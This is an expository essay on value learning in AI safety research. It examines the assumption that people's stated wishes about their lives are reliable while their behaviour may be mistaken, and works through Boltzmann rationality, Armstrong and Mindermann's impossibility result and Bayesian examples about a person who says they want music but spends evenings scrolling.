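# Trusting what people say they want from life while treating their behaviour as possibly mistaken

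## The assumption and the exchange it comes from

In AI safety research, value learning is an approach in which an AI system infers what people want from data about them, instead of following a description its designers wrote by hand. The system has to decide how far a person's behaviour reflects what they want, because people procrastinate, give in to temptation and act on false beliefs. In late 2018, the AI researcher Rohin Shah drew one answer from a proposal by Wei Dai. On this view, anything a person does may be a mistake, except what they say about how they want their own life to go. Such a statement is a stated wish, and the assumption that only stated wishes are safe from error is the stated-wish model.

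Suppose a person says they want music in their life but spends most evenings scrolling on a phone. An assistant that learns from this behaviour will infer that the person likes scrolling and supply more of it. An assistant built on the stated-wish model will try to make room for music. Either assistant could be wrong about what the person wants. The person may be scrolling against their own intentions because they are tired, or their talk of music may be left over from adolescence and no longer describe anything they care about.

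### Why a system that learns values needs a model of mistakes

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, describes the basic method in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. The system observes what its user says and does, infers the user's preferences, and then tries to improve the world according to those preferences, perhaps asking questions along the way. The method is attractive because nobody has to write the preferences down. That is hard to do well, since even a small error in a written goal can lead a capable system to bad results. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called the challenge of inferring preferences the value learning problem, a name still used in, for example, *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

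The best-known technical version is inverse reinforcement learning, which starts from observed behaviour and searches for the reward function behind it. A reward function is a rule that scores outcomes by how good they are. Ordinary reinforcement learning works in the other direction, searching for behaviour that earns a high score under a given reward function. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) describe training language models on human preferences as similar in spirit.

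Most of this work has modest aims. In *What is narrow value learning?* (2019), Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, used "narrow" for systems that behave as people want within some domain, which may be as small as a person's taste in food or as wide as their life goals. His earlier post, *What is ambitious value learning?*, describes the search for a utility function (here the same thing as a reward function) good enough that a system more capable than people could maximise it and leave people better off than they could have made themselves. Shah treated this as a problem of definition. He granted the system unlimited computing power and unlimited data, including the reactions of a person placed in any simulated surroundings, with false memories of how they got there. This removes the engineering difficulties and leaves the question of whether all that data would determine what the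 person wants.

Christiano's argument shows why it might not. Suppose the system holds a person's complete policy, a table of what they would do after any sequence of observations. It can then predict the person perfectly, but if it acts on those predictions, it does exactly what the person would have done, which in the case of music and the phone means scrolling. To do better than the person, the system has to depart from the table somewhere. Deciding where requires a mistake model, which identifies the parts of the person's conduct that conflict with what they really want and should therefore be discarded. This is why Christiano calls the error model "the main affair".

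A system also cannot learn its mistake model in the usual way, by training for accurate prediction. "This person loves scrolling" and "this person loves music but has no willpower after seven o'clock" may fit the same evening behaviour equally well, and there is a proof that behaviour alone cannot settle such questions. Christiano accepts that a simple mistake model is good enough in a narrow domain, such as driving from one place to another. He does not think it is enough for designing a city or running a company, and he doubts that a list of human imperfections would be easier to write than a complete model of human behaviour.

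The commonly used simple model, called the Boltzmann model, treats error as noise. The probability that a person takes action *a* is proportional to exp(β·R(*a*)), where R(*a*) is the action's reward and β, the rationality coefficient, measures how reliably the person chooses actions with higher reward. When β is 0, a choice carries no information about what the person wants. As β approaches infinity, the probability of error approaches zero. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), standard methods of learning from human ratings hold β fixed, which amounts to assuming that people's errors are random slips rather than systematic biases.

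The phone example shows the problem with that. Suppose the person scrolls on six evenings out of seven and plays music on the seventh. Odds of six to one mean that β·(R(phone) − R(music)) = ln 6, or about 1.8, so with β = 1 the inferred reward for the phone is 1.8 units higher than for music. Lowering β, which means trusting the evenings less, widens this gap. Halving β doubles it to 3.6, because when choices are noisier, only a stronger preference could produce the same six-to-one record. No positive value of β puts music ahead. Shah made the general point in an interview with Daniel Filan (2020) that if people make the same mistake every time, a system with this model will infer that they wanted to.

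Other models of mistakes assume a particular weakness. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) uses hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward of value V after a delay D has a present value of V/(1 + kD), where k measures impatience. For example, a person might value playing music at 10, but get that reward only after two hours of practice, and value scrolling on their phone at 4, with no delay. If k is 1 per hour, then at seven in the evening music has a present value of 10/3, about 3.3, so the person chooses the phone. At nine that morning, ten hours earlier, the present values were 10/13 for music and 4/11 for the phone, so the person preferred music by about two to one. They plan to play and then scroll, although the value they place on each reward hasn't changed. A system that assumes this formula can therefore recognise that someone who scrolls in the evenings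 may still value music more. It will go wrong if the person scrolls for another reason, such as loneliness.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues model a person who is still finding out what they like, such as a viewer who tries several genres of film before settling on thrillers. Such a person's early choices are weak evidence of their taste. But one of the two models assumes that the learner's average loss per choice approaches zero over time, so for a person who is still scrolling after ten years, it leads to much the same conclusion as the model of pure noise.

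### Wei Dai's proposal and Shah's reading of it

The stated-wish model came from the comments on *What is ambitious value learning?*. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long taken part in online discussions of AI safety, first confirmed that the unlimited data included people in simulated worlds with false memories. He then pointed out that different experiences would make someone a different person with different values, so their reactions across all those simulated lives would not form one complete and consistent utility function. The person with the phone might live for music if they were brought up among violinists, but never miss it if they were brought up in a house without instruments.

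Shah suggested starting from the person as they are now, with their real memories, and simulating only forwards. But he added that if different experiences do lead to different values, the problem extends well beyond ambitious value learning, to any scheme in which an AI system maximises expected utility on people's behalf.

Dai replied, "Maybe it's not that bad?" and sketched a two-stage procedure. In the first stage, the system learns from the present person only how they want their life to go before they have worked out their full values. Dai imagined that people might ask for a safe and supportive environment to think, talk to others and work on the philosophical problems, with help and safeguards from the AI but no other strong optimising force acting on them. In the second stage, the system computes a range of lives that fit this wish and learns the full utility function only from those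 lives.

The proposal addresses Dai's own worry by letting the person choose which of their possible selves count. But they choose the conditions, not the outcome. The person with the phone might ask for a year with fewer distractions, a good teacher and some friends who play. Suppose that in most of the lives that fit this request, they give up the instrument in the third month and take up gardening. The utility function learned in the second stage would then favour gardening, although the person had asked for music.

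Shah replied that this was still ambitious value learning, with a fixed structure for getting from behaviour to values. The system would use a very small part of the person's policy: their present answers about how they want their life to go, and then their behaviour in the lives they chose. He offered what he called a mediocre analogy with AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which learns the game around a search procedure that its designers built in. He identified the stated-wish model as the proposal's assumption about human error. He thought it a "better mistake model than most" and said that it could work, but warned that it hardcodes an assumption about people that could be false. For example, people say they want autonomy and freedom from manipulation, when they might have been better off letting the AI make arguments to them about what they care about. Dai answered that his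 own wishes for his life were almost certainly mistaken or second best, which has become the main objection to the model.

Neither man was defending the stated-wish model as true. Dai had proposed a procedure, and he found Shah's translation of it "a bit of a stretch". Shah was writing a series of posts to show that ambitious value learning is difficult and probably the wrong thing to aim for, and he used mistake models to identify what a proposal relies on. His post *Future directions for ambitious value learning*, of 11 November 2018, cites the thread as a good example of this way of thinking, applied to a scheme that does not obviously fit it. The same post notes that what people say and what they do both count as behaviour, and that Shah knew of no work on resolving conflicts between them. Two years later he told Filan that he no longer accepted the premise behind his early work in the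 area, that a superintelligent system would look like a maximiser of expected utility. The stated-wish model does not depend on that premise, because an ordinary assistant also has to decide how to interpret conflicts between what people say and what they do.

### What the assumption claims

The stated-wish model divides a person's policy into two parts: their answers when asked how they want their own life to go, and everything else they would do or say. In the model, the answers agree with the person's utility function, while anything in the second part may or may not agree with it.

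An act can only be a mistake relative to some standard. In the thread under *What is ambitious value learning?*, Shah proposed that if we can rank all the courses of action open to people, then some utility function recommends the best of them, and that function can serve as the true one. Another commenter found this obscure because "best" is a normative word and nobody had said what it meant here. Shah agreed that he was speaking normatively. The stated-wish model specifies which evidence about the standard a system should believe, but it doesn't explain what makes the standard correct.

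The phrase "could be mistaken" is much weaker than "is uninformative", so the model can be read strictly or leniently. On a strict reading, the system ignores everything except stated wishes. In terms of the rationality coefficient, β is infinite for the wishes and zero for everything else. Such a system can learn that the person wants music in their life, but it can't use their record collection or the guitar in their cupboard to work out whether that means playing the cello or having the radio on at breakfast. On a lenient reading, behaviour still counts as fallible evidence about whatever the stated wishes leave open, so β for behaviour is above zero. The records then suggest jazz, and the guitar suggests that the person once meant to play. On either reading, the wish prevails if it conflicts with behaviour.

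The lenient reading is more natural, but it needs a rule for deciding what a wish doesn't cover, and Shah's one-sentence formulation doesn't contain one. "I want music in my life" doesn't mention phones, so a lenient system could take the scrolling as a sign that the person needs rest in the evening, and move the music to Saturday morning. It could also take the wish to mean music in the evenings, in which case the scrolling contradicts the wish and the system would disregard it as evidence of what the person wants.

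Dai's second stage learns the full utility function from how people behave in the lives they have asked for, so it cannot work on the strict reading, under which behaviour carries no information. The two-stage proposal must therefore also assume, as the stated-wish model does not, that people's behaviour becomes much better evidence of what they want when they have chosen their own conditions. This is plausible for someone with a teacher, free time and no phone in the room. But it could be false even if people's stated wishes are right, since someone may ask for the right year and then waste it.

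### Which statements count as wishes

The stated-wish model exempts from error only people's wishes about their own life, and many of the things they say about what they like are not such wishes. Four stars for a recording is a rating of a single item. "I would feel better if I practised tonight" is a prediction about feelings, and a diary could show it to be wrong. "People ought to support their local orchestra" is a moral opinion, which a person can hold while wanting no music at all. Evidence that people get these statements wrong does not count directly against the model.

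The same goes for instructions about particular choices. In an online experiment with real stakes, *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) compared guiding an AI agent's decisions on a person's behalf with a prompt the person wrote and with a record of their past choices. On average, the past choices conveyed people's preferences better, largely because participants had trouble putting those preferences into words. The task required more precision than saying what one wants from life, since an answer such as "music" gives a direction and need not settle any particular decision. Even so, people probably have some trouble putting their larger wishes into words too.

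Current systems seldom ask for anything larger. In *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration*, Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) write mainly about office work. They find that research on drawing out users' goals concentrates on the task in hand, with little support for longer-term aspirations. They also cite Bond and colleagues (2008), who found that people often leave out objectives they later recognise as important. An omission is not an error in the model's sense, since someone who forgets to mention their friends has said nothing false about music. But on the strict reading, whatever goes unsaid has no weight, so a system could fill the person's life with music at the expense of the friends. On the lenient reading, years of Sunday lunches with them would carry some weight.

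Lukas, a commenter in the 2018 thread, explained the intuition for singling out wishes about one's life. He identified with the life goals he had reached by reflection much more than with the appetites, such as those for esteem, comfort and distraction, that an observer would infer from watching him in different surroundings. He would change himself to pursue his life goals more efficiently if he could, and he thought this mattered for the same reason that we don't count cognitive biases among a person's values. He also said he was probably unusual in this. Shah replied that reflective goals may themselves depend on accident, such as which of two convincing moral arguments a person happens to hear.

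Whether a system should favour the music or the phone depends on how reliable people's wishes about their own lives are. It also depends on how reliable those wishes must be before trusting them completely serves a person better than learning from what the person does.

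## What behaviour cannot settle and what trusting the stated wish adds

A designer can't choose between the wish for music and the evenings on the phone from data about behaviour alone, however much there is. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They split a person into two parts, a reward function and a planner. The reward function R gives every action in every situation a score between −1 and 1. The planner p, which contains all the person's reasoning, habits and biases, turns those scores into conduct, called the policy π, so p(R) = π.

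As in Christiano's argument, the system already knows the person's whole policy π and only has to infer the reward R from it. A planner and reward (p, R) are compatible with the person if p(R) = π. The two explanations of the evenings on the phone are both compatible pairs. One pairs a love of music with a planner that mistakenly chooses screens after seven o'clock. The other pairs a love of scrolling, and a liking for telling people about music, with a planner that never makes mistakes.

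Armstrong and Mindermann's Theorem 1 states that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner produces π from that reward function. The one-line proof uses a planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives. Such a planner produces the same week of scrolling whether the reward function favours music, penalises it or favours collecting stamps. Observation can therefore rule out planners that could never produce π, but it can't rule out any reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann regard this as a case of Hume's point that no "ought" follows from an "is" without a further premise.

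The system also cannot guarantee low regret by acting cautiously. Its regret is the gap between what the best policy would have earned under the person's true reward function and what its own policy earns. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues that, whatever the system does, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible. Suppose that under R the best life scores 10, the worst scores 0, and the system brings about a life that scores 7. Its regret is 3. Under −R every score changes sign, so the worst life becomes the best, with a score of 0, and the system's choice scores −7. Its regret is then 7. Whichever life the system brings about, the two regrets add up to 10, so at least one of them must be 5 or more.

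Researchers had long known of a milder ambiguity in inferring rewards from behaviour. Doubling every reward, or adding the same amount to each, does not change which action is best. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), even a system that knows exactly how the person plans can recover the reward only up to a "potential", a quantity attached to each state. For example, a bonus that the person gains on entering the kitchen and loses on leaving it would not affect where they go. Watching someone in more environments can resolve some of this ambiguity, but not the ambiguity in Theorem 1, because π already covers every situation the person could be in.

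### Why a preference for simple explanations does not help

Physicists have a similar problem, since many different laws fit any finite set of measurements, and they usually cope by preferring the simple ones. A system might likewise prefer the simplest account of a person. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the thing being measured. They then construct three absurd pairs that are all compatible with π and very simple by this measure.

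In the pair (p_π, 0), the person wants nothing. Every outcome scores zero, and the planner follows π regardless of reward. In the pair (p_g, R_π), the person wants exactly what they do. R_π gives 1 to whatever action π prescribes and 0 to any other, and the "greedy" planner p_g picks the action with the highest immediate score. The pair (−p_g, −R_π) reverses both parts, so the person hates everything they do and always picks the worst option. A system that accepted the zero reward would have no reason to do anything for the person with the phone. If it accepted R_π, it would keep them scrolling, and if it accepted −R_π, it would try to stop everything they now do, including practising on the one evening when they manage it.

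These pairs are short because each is easy to build from the policy. Any compatible pair contains the policy, since applying p to R yields π, and a few more lines of code turn π into (p_π, 0) or either of the others. So none of the three is much longer than the shortest compatible pair. The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, as Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge. Someone could design a language in which the sensible account of the person is the single symbol "0" and every other account is long, but they would have to know the sensible account first. Measuring simplicity by running time as well as length doesn't solve the problem either.

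The same trick works on the account most people would accept. Suppose the pair (p, R) describes someone who loves music and friends but has little willpower in the evenings. Define −p as the planner that reverses the sign of any reward function before applying p. Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π, so every observation fits equally well with a person who loathes music and friends but pursues them with the same lapses. The reversal adds only a couple of minus signs to the program. If they take three bits, a rule that halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit will favour the music lover by eight to one. Further observation will never improve those odds, because both accounts predict exactly the same behaviour.

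Armstrong and Mindermann also believe that the sensible pair is much longer than the absurd ones, so a preference for simplicity would select against it. Their support for this conjecture is mixed. They point out that a sensible pair has to specify the size of every bias, including why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They add that judgements of rationality vary between cultures and even within one person, and that thousands of years of thought have produced no simple recipe for rationality. This shows that the sensible pair is complicated. But human behaviour is complicated too, and the shortest program for it might include the person's real wants and weaknesses. If so, a preference for simplicity would work better against the absurd pairs than they expect, but it would still give the sensible pair only a slight, fixed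 advantage over the reversed one.

### Brains, and other people's opinions

If a system can't tell from behaviour what a person wants, perhaps it should look inside their head. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss this in an appendix, using a game of poker. Alice holds a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he has the two remaining tens. She can call or fold, and she calls. If she wants money, she has worked out from the cards that Bob probably doesn't have the tens. If she is in love with Bob and wants him to win, she has concluded from his confidence that he does. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, but they lead to the same action. Her mental program would differ, because in the first case she estimates her chances from the cards and in the second from Bob's manner. Reading the program would show which she wants, provided that a variable labelled "chance of winning"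 really represents the chance of winning. Neurons have no labels, so somebody has to decide what each part of the brain represents.

Sometimes even a fully labelled program does not settle what an agent wants. *Humans have no values*, an earlier forum version of the result, describes a machine whose whole program is to press one button until an outsider presses a switch, and then to press a second button instead. The post offers two readings of the switch, and nothing in the code favours either. The switch may be like coercive brain surgery, which makes the machine act against its wishes, or like a release from tiresome social duties, which lets the machine at last do as it likes.

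This conclusion seems too strong, because people work out what others want every day. The sister and old teacher of the person with the phone would probably agree that the person "really" wants to play. *Is my result wrong* proposes an answer to this objection: people have much the same machinery for empathy, so any two observers of a third person tend to reach similar conclusions. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong (2019) concluded that having certain preferences is an interpretation that others adopt for some purpose, not a fact about a person. He was answering a reader, Veedrac, who had objected that simplicity might still distinguish someone who competently seeks good outcomes from someone who seeks bad ones and always fails. Armstrong replied that the competent person seems simpler to human observers because humans already have the machinery for seeing people that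 way, and that an AI system without it would have no such bias.

Someone can accept the theorem without following Armstrong that far. A realist about wants could hold that the person does in fact love music, but that behaviour isn't enough to establish it. Either way, a designer who wants an assistant to use the sister's verdict has to add it as an assumption.

### From regret to human answers

The result still holds if we ask the person what they want, because speech is part of the policy. "I want music in my life" is a sequence of sounds that π prescribes when someone asks a certain question. The reward function R_π gives the person a reward of 1 for making those sounds, just as it does for picking up the phone. Even a transcript of everything they ever say would fit a sincere lover of music, someone who enjoys sounding cultured, or someone who tries to hide a love of music and always fails,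 so someone has to decide to take the words as true.

Armstrong calls such a decision a normative assumption, and he explained the idea in two forum posts from 2017. In *Normative assumptions*, the post about regret, he defined it as an assumption that distinguishes between two pairs that produce the same policy. Observation can't supply this assumption, so he treats it as part of defining what the person wants, not discovering it. A system can apply the assumption by adjusting the probabilities of the two pairs in advance, or by making an extra adjustment each time it observes something relevant, such as an expression of regret. One commenter replied that this takes moral anti-realism for granted, and that a realist could give an equally good account.

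The assumption Armstrong tried was that people's expressions of regret are accurate. In his example, a person has an even chance of receiving a sword or an iPhone, and then says either "I'm happy with my gift" or "I'm unhappy with my gift". This person says they are happy after a sword and unhappy after an iPhone. Four numbers describe what they might want:

- *a* is how much more they value the sword than the iPhone;
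- *b* is how much they like saying "happy" rather than "unhappy", whatever the gift;
- *c* is how much more they like saying "happy" when the gift was the sword;
- *d* is how much more they like saying "happy" when the gift was the iPhone.

Any of the four can be negative. Armstrong considers only two planners, one that always picks the best available option and one that always picks the worst.

If the planner is rational, saying "happy" after the sword implies that *b* + *c* is at least 0, and saying "unhappy" after the iPhone implies that *b* + *d* is at most 0. If the planner is anti-rational, both inequalities are reversed. Neither planner constrains *a*, because the person had no influence over which gift arrived. So without a normative assumption, the system has learned how the person likes to talk about the gifts but not which one they want.

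Once the system assumes that expressed regret is accurate, it can conclude that *a* is at least 0, so the person doesn't prefer the iPhone. This rules out, for example, a rational person with *a* = −1, *b* = 0, *c* = 1 and *d* = −1, who prefers the iPhone but likes to complain about it. It doesn't rule out the anti-rational planner with *a* = 1, *b* = 0, *c* = −1 and *d* = 1, who wants the sword and wants to lie about it, but tells the truth because they are very bad at lying. The system therefore still can't tell whether the person is rational.

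Once expressed regret is assumed to be accurate, observing more behaviour can help. Suppose the person can also do things that make the sword more likely. If they try to get it and then say they are glad of it, they look rational. Planners that are rational about getting swords but perverse about discussing them still fit, but they are more complicated, and over many variants of the experiment a preference for simplicity begins to count against them. Simplicity therefore becomes useful once an assumption is supplied, but Armstrong saw that the assumption must be simple too. People may say they are delighted with a present because the person who gave it is in the room. If "expressed regret is accurate" needs a long list of such exceptions, the system must again separate complicated noise from complicated values. He also warned that a designer who relied on regret alone might produce a system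 that merely minimises regret.

He then asked why regret should be special. In *Normative assumptions*, the post about answers, emotions and narratives, he considered trusting what people say about their values in general. People lie and deceive themselves, so he imagined training a system on many such statements, along with people's judgements about which ones to believe. These judgements, however, are only more statements. He thought the result would be somewhat useful as a definition of human values but would probably fail badly in unusual cases.

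Armstrong looked at how people decide that something is a bias. In the best-known experiments on anchoring, people who have just heard a low, irrelevant number offer less for a product than people who have heard a high one. Almost everyone calls this a mistake. Armstrong imagined a seller who insults some customers and compliments others. He expected customers to pay more after a compliment, and thought observers would be less sure that this was irrational. He thought paying more after a compliment would seem perfectly sensible if the whole exchange were broadcast. The behaviour is alike in all three cases, but people judge it by whether its cause seems like something a person could care about. Armstrong therefore describes rationality as largely a theory of what doesn't matter. People would probably treat scrolling set off by a red dot on an icon as a lapse, but scrolling to see whether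 a friend has written as a preference.

He proposed first training a system to recognise the emotions and life stories that people treat as important, and only then letting it learn from their answers. He admitted that the system would still be learning from human answers, though more carefully selected ones, and that people's values and their stories about themselves are inconsistent and incomplete anyway.

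The stated-wish model is a normative assumption of the same kind. It is narrower than trusting human answers in general, and unlike regret, a wish can concern a life the person hasn't yet led. For the person with the phone, it rules out every reward function that ranks scrolling above music, including one on which they merely enjoy sounding cultured. As with the failed liar, some ambiguity remains, because the person may be weak-willed about screens or may do the opposite of what they want in everything. The system can decide about music without knowing which. But suppose the person also cooks dinner every night and has never expressed a wish about cooking. They probably like cooking if they are weak-willed only about screens, but they hate it if they always do the opposite of what they want. To learn from the cooking, the system needs a second normative assumption, that people tend to do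 what they want when they haven't stated a wish.

### Putting numbers on trust

The Boltzmann model includes that second assumption whenever its rationality coefficient β is positive. Its formula depends only on β multiplied by reward, so β with R predicts the same choices as −β with −R, which is the pair (−p, −R) in different notation. Researchers choose to exclude negative values of β, which lets them learn a good deal. For a person whose average loss per choice shrinks towards zero, Abdel Sadek and colleagues could guarantee only that a system learns the preferred action in each state. For a Boltzmann chooser, they could bound the error in the whole reward function, with a bound that depends on how often the person visits each state. They also note that the model is not a good picture of limited human reasoning, because a perfect Boltzmann chooser would have to know the exact value of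 every option.

The chance of choosing an option is proportional to exp(β·R). So if one of two options is better by 1 unit, a person picks it half the time when β is 0, about 73% of the time when β is 1, and about 99.3% of the time when β is 5.

A system can use the formula in reverse, to learn about rewards from choices. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that it can treat demonstrations, corrections, spoken instructions and even switching a robot off as choices of this kind, and update its beliefs by Bayes' rule after each. Suppose the system starts with even odds on two hypotheses about the person with the phone, one that an evening of music is 1 unit better than an evening of scrolling and the other that it is 1 unit worse. It then sees nine evenings of scrolling and one of music practice, and hears one stated wish for music, which it treats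 as a choice of music over the phone.

Each observation multiplies the odds by exp(β) in favour of the option the person picked. Two observations favour music and nine favour the phone, so if β is 1 for all of them, the odds for music are exp(2 − 9) = exp(−7), or about 1 to 1,100. The system then gives "music is better" a probability of about 0.1%. Under the strict reading of the stated-wish model, β is 0 for the evenings, so the ten evenings no longer count. If the system also gives the wish a β of 5, the odds for music are exp(5), or about 148 to 1, and the probability rises to about 99.3%, even though the person has said and done exactly the same things.

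In general, the log odds for music equal the wish's β minus eight times the evenings' β, because there were eight more evenings of scrolling than of music.

| β for evenings | β for the wish | Probability that music is better |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 5 | 4.7% |
| 0.1 | 5 | 98.5% |
| 0 | 5 | 99.3% |

The last figure only reproduces the reliability the system assumed, since a β of 5 means that a person will name the better of two options 99.3% of the time when the gap is 1 unit. The row with 0.1 for the evenings resembles the lenient reading, on which behaviour counts for a little. But enough evenings can outweigh a wish with any finite β. At 0.1 per evening, fifty more evenings spent scrolling than not will balance the wish, and beyond that the system will conclude that the person prefers the phone. For the wish to prevail however long the conflict goes on, its β has to be infinite.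 Jeon and colleagues show that a choice then acts as a constraint rather than as evidence to weigh, so the system rejects every reward function on which the person chose something less than the best.

The 0.1% is also doubtful, because it treats the nine evenings as independent pieces of evidence about music. If the same tiredness lay behind all of them, they are closer to a single piece of evidence. Counting them once, with β = 1 throughout, gives odds of exp(2 − 1), or a 73% chance that music is better. So part of what the stated-wish model corrects is the Boltzmann model's overcounting of evidence, which a designer could fix without assuming that wishes are infallible.

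Using different values of β for different evidence is sensible in itself. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, argued for it because comparing two options can be much easier than demonstrating the best one. They also tested a way to measure β. They gave a real or simulated person a known reward function to pursue, such as points for squares of certain colours in a small grid, and fitted β to the person's choices. In the simulations, this led to better inferences than the usual default of 1, especially when the choices were very noisy, and overestimating β was more harmful than underestimating it. But this method only works if the experimenter knows the reward function. Nobody can give a person a known reward function for their life and check whether their wishes agree with it, so the β of 5 for the wish is a guess. Evidence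 about it has to come from things like later satisfaction or regret, and using those requires a decision to trust them.

### What a wish leaves open

The calculation also assumed that "I want music in my life" means the person prefers music to the phone on an ordinary evening, which the person never said. Jeon and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with the instruction "Do not go over the water". Only outcomes have rewards, so before a system can learn from a sentence, it needs a set of things the speaker could have said instead and a "grounding function", a rule that connects each possible sentence with outcomes.

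What a stated wish adds depends on which alternatives the system thinks the person was choosing among and which lives it takes the wish to cover. If the person said "music" when asked which hobby they would like more time for, the alternatives were things like painting and tennis, so the answer ranks music above tennis but doesn't compare it with the phone. For spoken instructions, Jeon and colleagues ground a sentence in all the courses of action that satisfy it, each equally likely. A wish for music would then cover the lives of an orchestral cellist, someone who has the radio on at breakfast, and a touring musician who never sees their family. If the person would score these lives 8, 5 and −4, the sentence is worth their average, which is 3. When the person chooses it over "I want a quiet life", whose average is perhaps 2, the system learns that the musical lives are better on average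 than the quiet ones, but not that it should avoid the tour. Trusting the wish completely wouldn't help, because the touring musician's life also satisfies it.

In the thread under *What is ambitious value learning?*, Wei Dai partly allowed for this by describing the product of his first stage as a partial utility function, "or some other kind of data structure". A partial function ranks some lives and leaves others unranked. Two lives with equal amounts of music may differ in where the person lives, whether they have children and how they earn money, and the wish gives no reason to prefer either.

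Armstrong's later research agenda starts from similar fragments. *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9* describes them as simple judgements that A is better than B, each tied to the person's mental picture of the world, which the system must combine into a utility function over whole histories of the world. When the person wished for music, they may have pictured a free evening rather than one with a sick child at home. This seldom causes trouble in familiar surroundings, because what people say, do and regret usually roughly agrees. *Why we need a theory of human values* warns that these sources may conflict in extreme and unprecedented situations, and that a system would then need a further rule for choosing between them. The stated-wish model is such a rule, but it gives no answer if the person has never imagined the situation and so has no wish about it.

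A reward function may not capture even a long and careful set of wishes. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that preferences don't capture the full meaning of human values, and that utility functions don't allow for the possibility that some values have no common measure. Suppose a person says on Monday that they would rather join an orchestra abroad than stay near their parents, and on Thursday that they would rather stay. A system that trusts both statements completely can keep only the reward functions that assign the two lives exactly equal reward. But if the two lives were equally good, a slightly higher salary from the orchestra would decide the choice, and many people in that position would find that the extra money didn't help them choose.

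## How much a wrong wish costs when it is fully trusted

When Wei Dai said in 2018 that he was almost certainly mistaken about how he wanted his life to go, Shah agreed that the model that trusts stated wishes was incorrect. But Shah thought a system built on it might still infer a utility function "sufficiently close that we get a great future". He added that missing the true utility function might leave people only very slightly worse off than the best they could have had.

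He would be right if the errors were small for every life the system could bring about. Suppose the score that the system infers for each life, on a scale from 0 to 10, is within 0.25 of the true score. At worst, it overrates the life it chooses by 0.25 and underrates the best life by 0.25, so the person ends up at most 0.5 below the best. But trusting a false wish tends to produce a large error in the score of the life the system chooses. If the person with the phone is wrong about music, the system may score thousands of other lives accurately but choose the musical one because it badly overrates it.

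### Why overrating a wish is worse than underrating it

Ghosal and colleagues worked out what happens when a system overestimates β, which measures how reliably a person's choices track reward. Suppose a person picks option *c* when another option, *c*\*, would have given them Δ more reward. Under the Boltzmann model, the probability of choosing *c* is exp(β·R(*c*)) divided by the sum of exp(β·R) over all the options. That sum includes exp(β·R(*c*\*)), so the probability is at most exp(−β·Δ). As the assumed β rises, the probability that the system assigns to the person's actual choice under their actual reward function therefore falls exponentially.

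With two options 1 unit apart, the probability of picking the worse one falls from 27% at a β of 1 to 0.005% at a β of 10, and to zero if β is infinite. When a person picks the worse option, Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of the true reward function by this figure. Once a reward function's probability is zero, it stays zero whatever the system observes afterwards. So if β is infinite and a person says they want music but would be better off without it, the system rules out their true reward function at the first answer, and even ten miserable years at the piano wouldn't change that.

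Treating a reliable person as less reliable than they are usually does less harm. Suppose music is better than the phone by only 0.1, and the person correctly picks music. At a β of 1, this choice has a probability of 52% if the gap is 0.1 and 73% if the gap is 1, so the system leans towards the larger gap and overestimates how much the person prefers music. But it gets the direction right and stays unsure enough for later evidence to correct it. The example also shows that Ghosal and colleagues go too far when they argue that, if someone never makes mistakes, their true reward function is among the best explanations of their choices at any finite β.

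Ghosal and colleagues advise designers who lack a good estimate of β to err on the low side. This is sound advice for one kind of evidence at a time. But when a person's stated wishes conflict with how they spend their evenings, lowering β for the wishes alone gives the evenings more influence. The strict version of the stated-wish model follows the advice for behaviour, with a β of zero, but departs from it as far as possible for wishes, with an infinite β.

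In their simulations on a coloured grid, a program used five examples of a simulated person's feedback to judge between 1,000 possible reward functions. The program's regret was 0 if it did as well as it would have done with the true reward function, and 1 if it did no better than by moving at random. One simulated person overvalued immediate rewards and paid attention mainly to the most intense moments. For this person, the program's regret was 0.37 with the default β of 1, 0.11 with a β fitted to the person and 0.05 with an exact model of both biases. The standard errors are around 0.1, so the difference between the last two figures could easily be due to chance, and the evidence that the default does worse is only moderately strong.

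Fitting β did not help when the simulated person was optimistic, meaning they overestimated the chance of good outcomes. Some levels of optimism produced behaviour that no Boltzmann chooser would closely match, whatever its reward function. This exception is worrying because a wish about one's life seems more likely to be distorted by optimism than by a random slip. Someone who wishes for a life in music, for example, may be picturing the concerts and not the practice.

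Ghosal and colleagues also tested seven real people, aged 21 to 58. For each of five assigned reward functions, each person gave five demonstrations and compared five pairs of routes. Slippery controls made the demonstrations hard. Fitting β improved what the program inferred from the demonstrations but made little difference for the comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was largest when the program could choose which kind of feedback to ask for.

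That is mildly encouraging for a system that trusts what people say over what they do, since these people judged routes much better than they steered. But the researchers had told them which squares were worth points, so the study shows that people can apply a goal they have been given, which is easier than working out their own.

### Ten wishes with one mistake behind them

Suppose people's wishes about their lives are right four times in five. For a gap of 1 unit, this means β is ln 4, or about 1.39. If the system starts from even odds, one wish for music gives odds of 4 to 1 that music is better. A careful designer might have the assistant ask again, on other days and in other words. If the person answers "music" ten times and the system treats the answers as independent, the odds become 4 to the power of 10, or about a million to one.

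But if the person wrongly believes that they would enjoy performing, that belief may be behind all ten answers. The ten answers then provide no more information than one, and the odds should still be 4 to 1. The system puts the chance of a mistake at one in a million when it is really one in five. It will also need much more evidence to correct its estimate. If each evening on the phone has a β of 0.1, it takes 14 evenings to bring odds of 4 to 1 back to even, and 139 to do the same for odds of a million to one.

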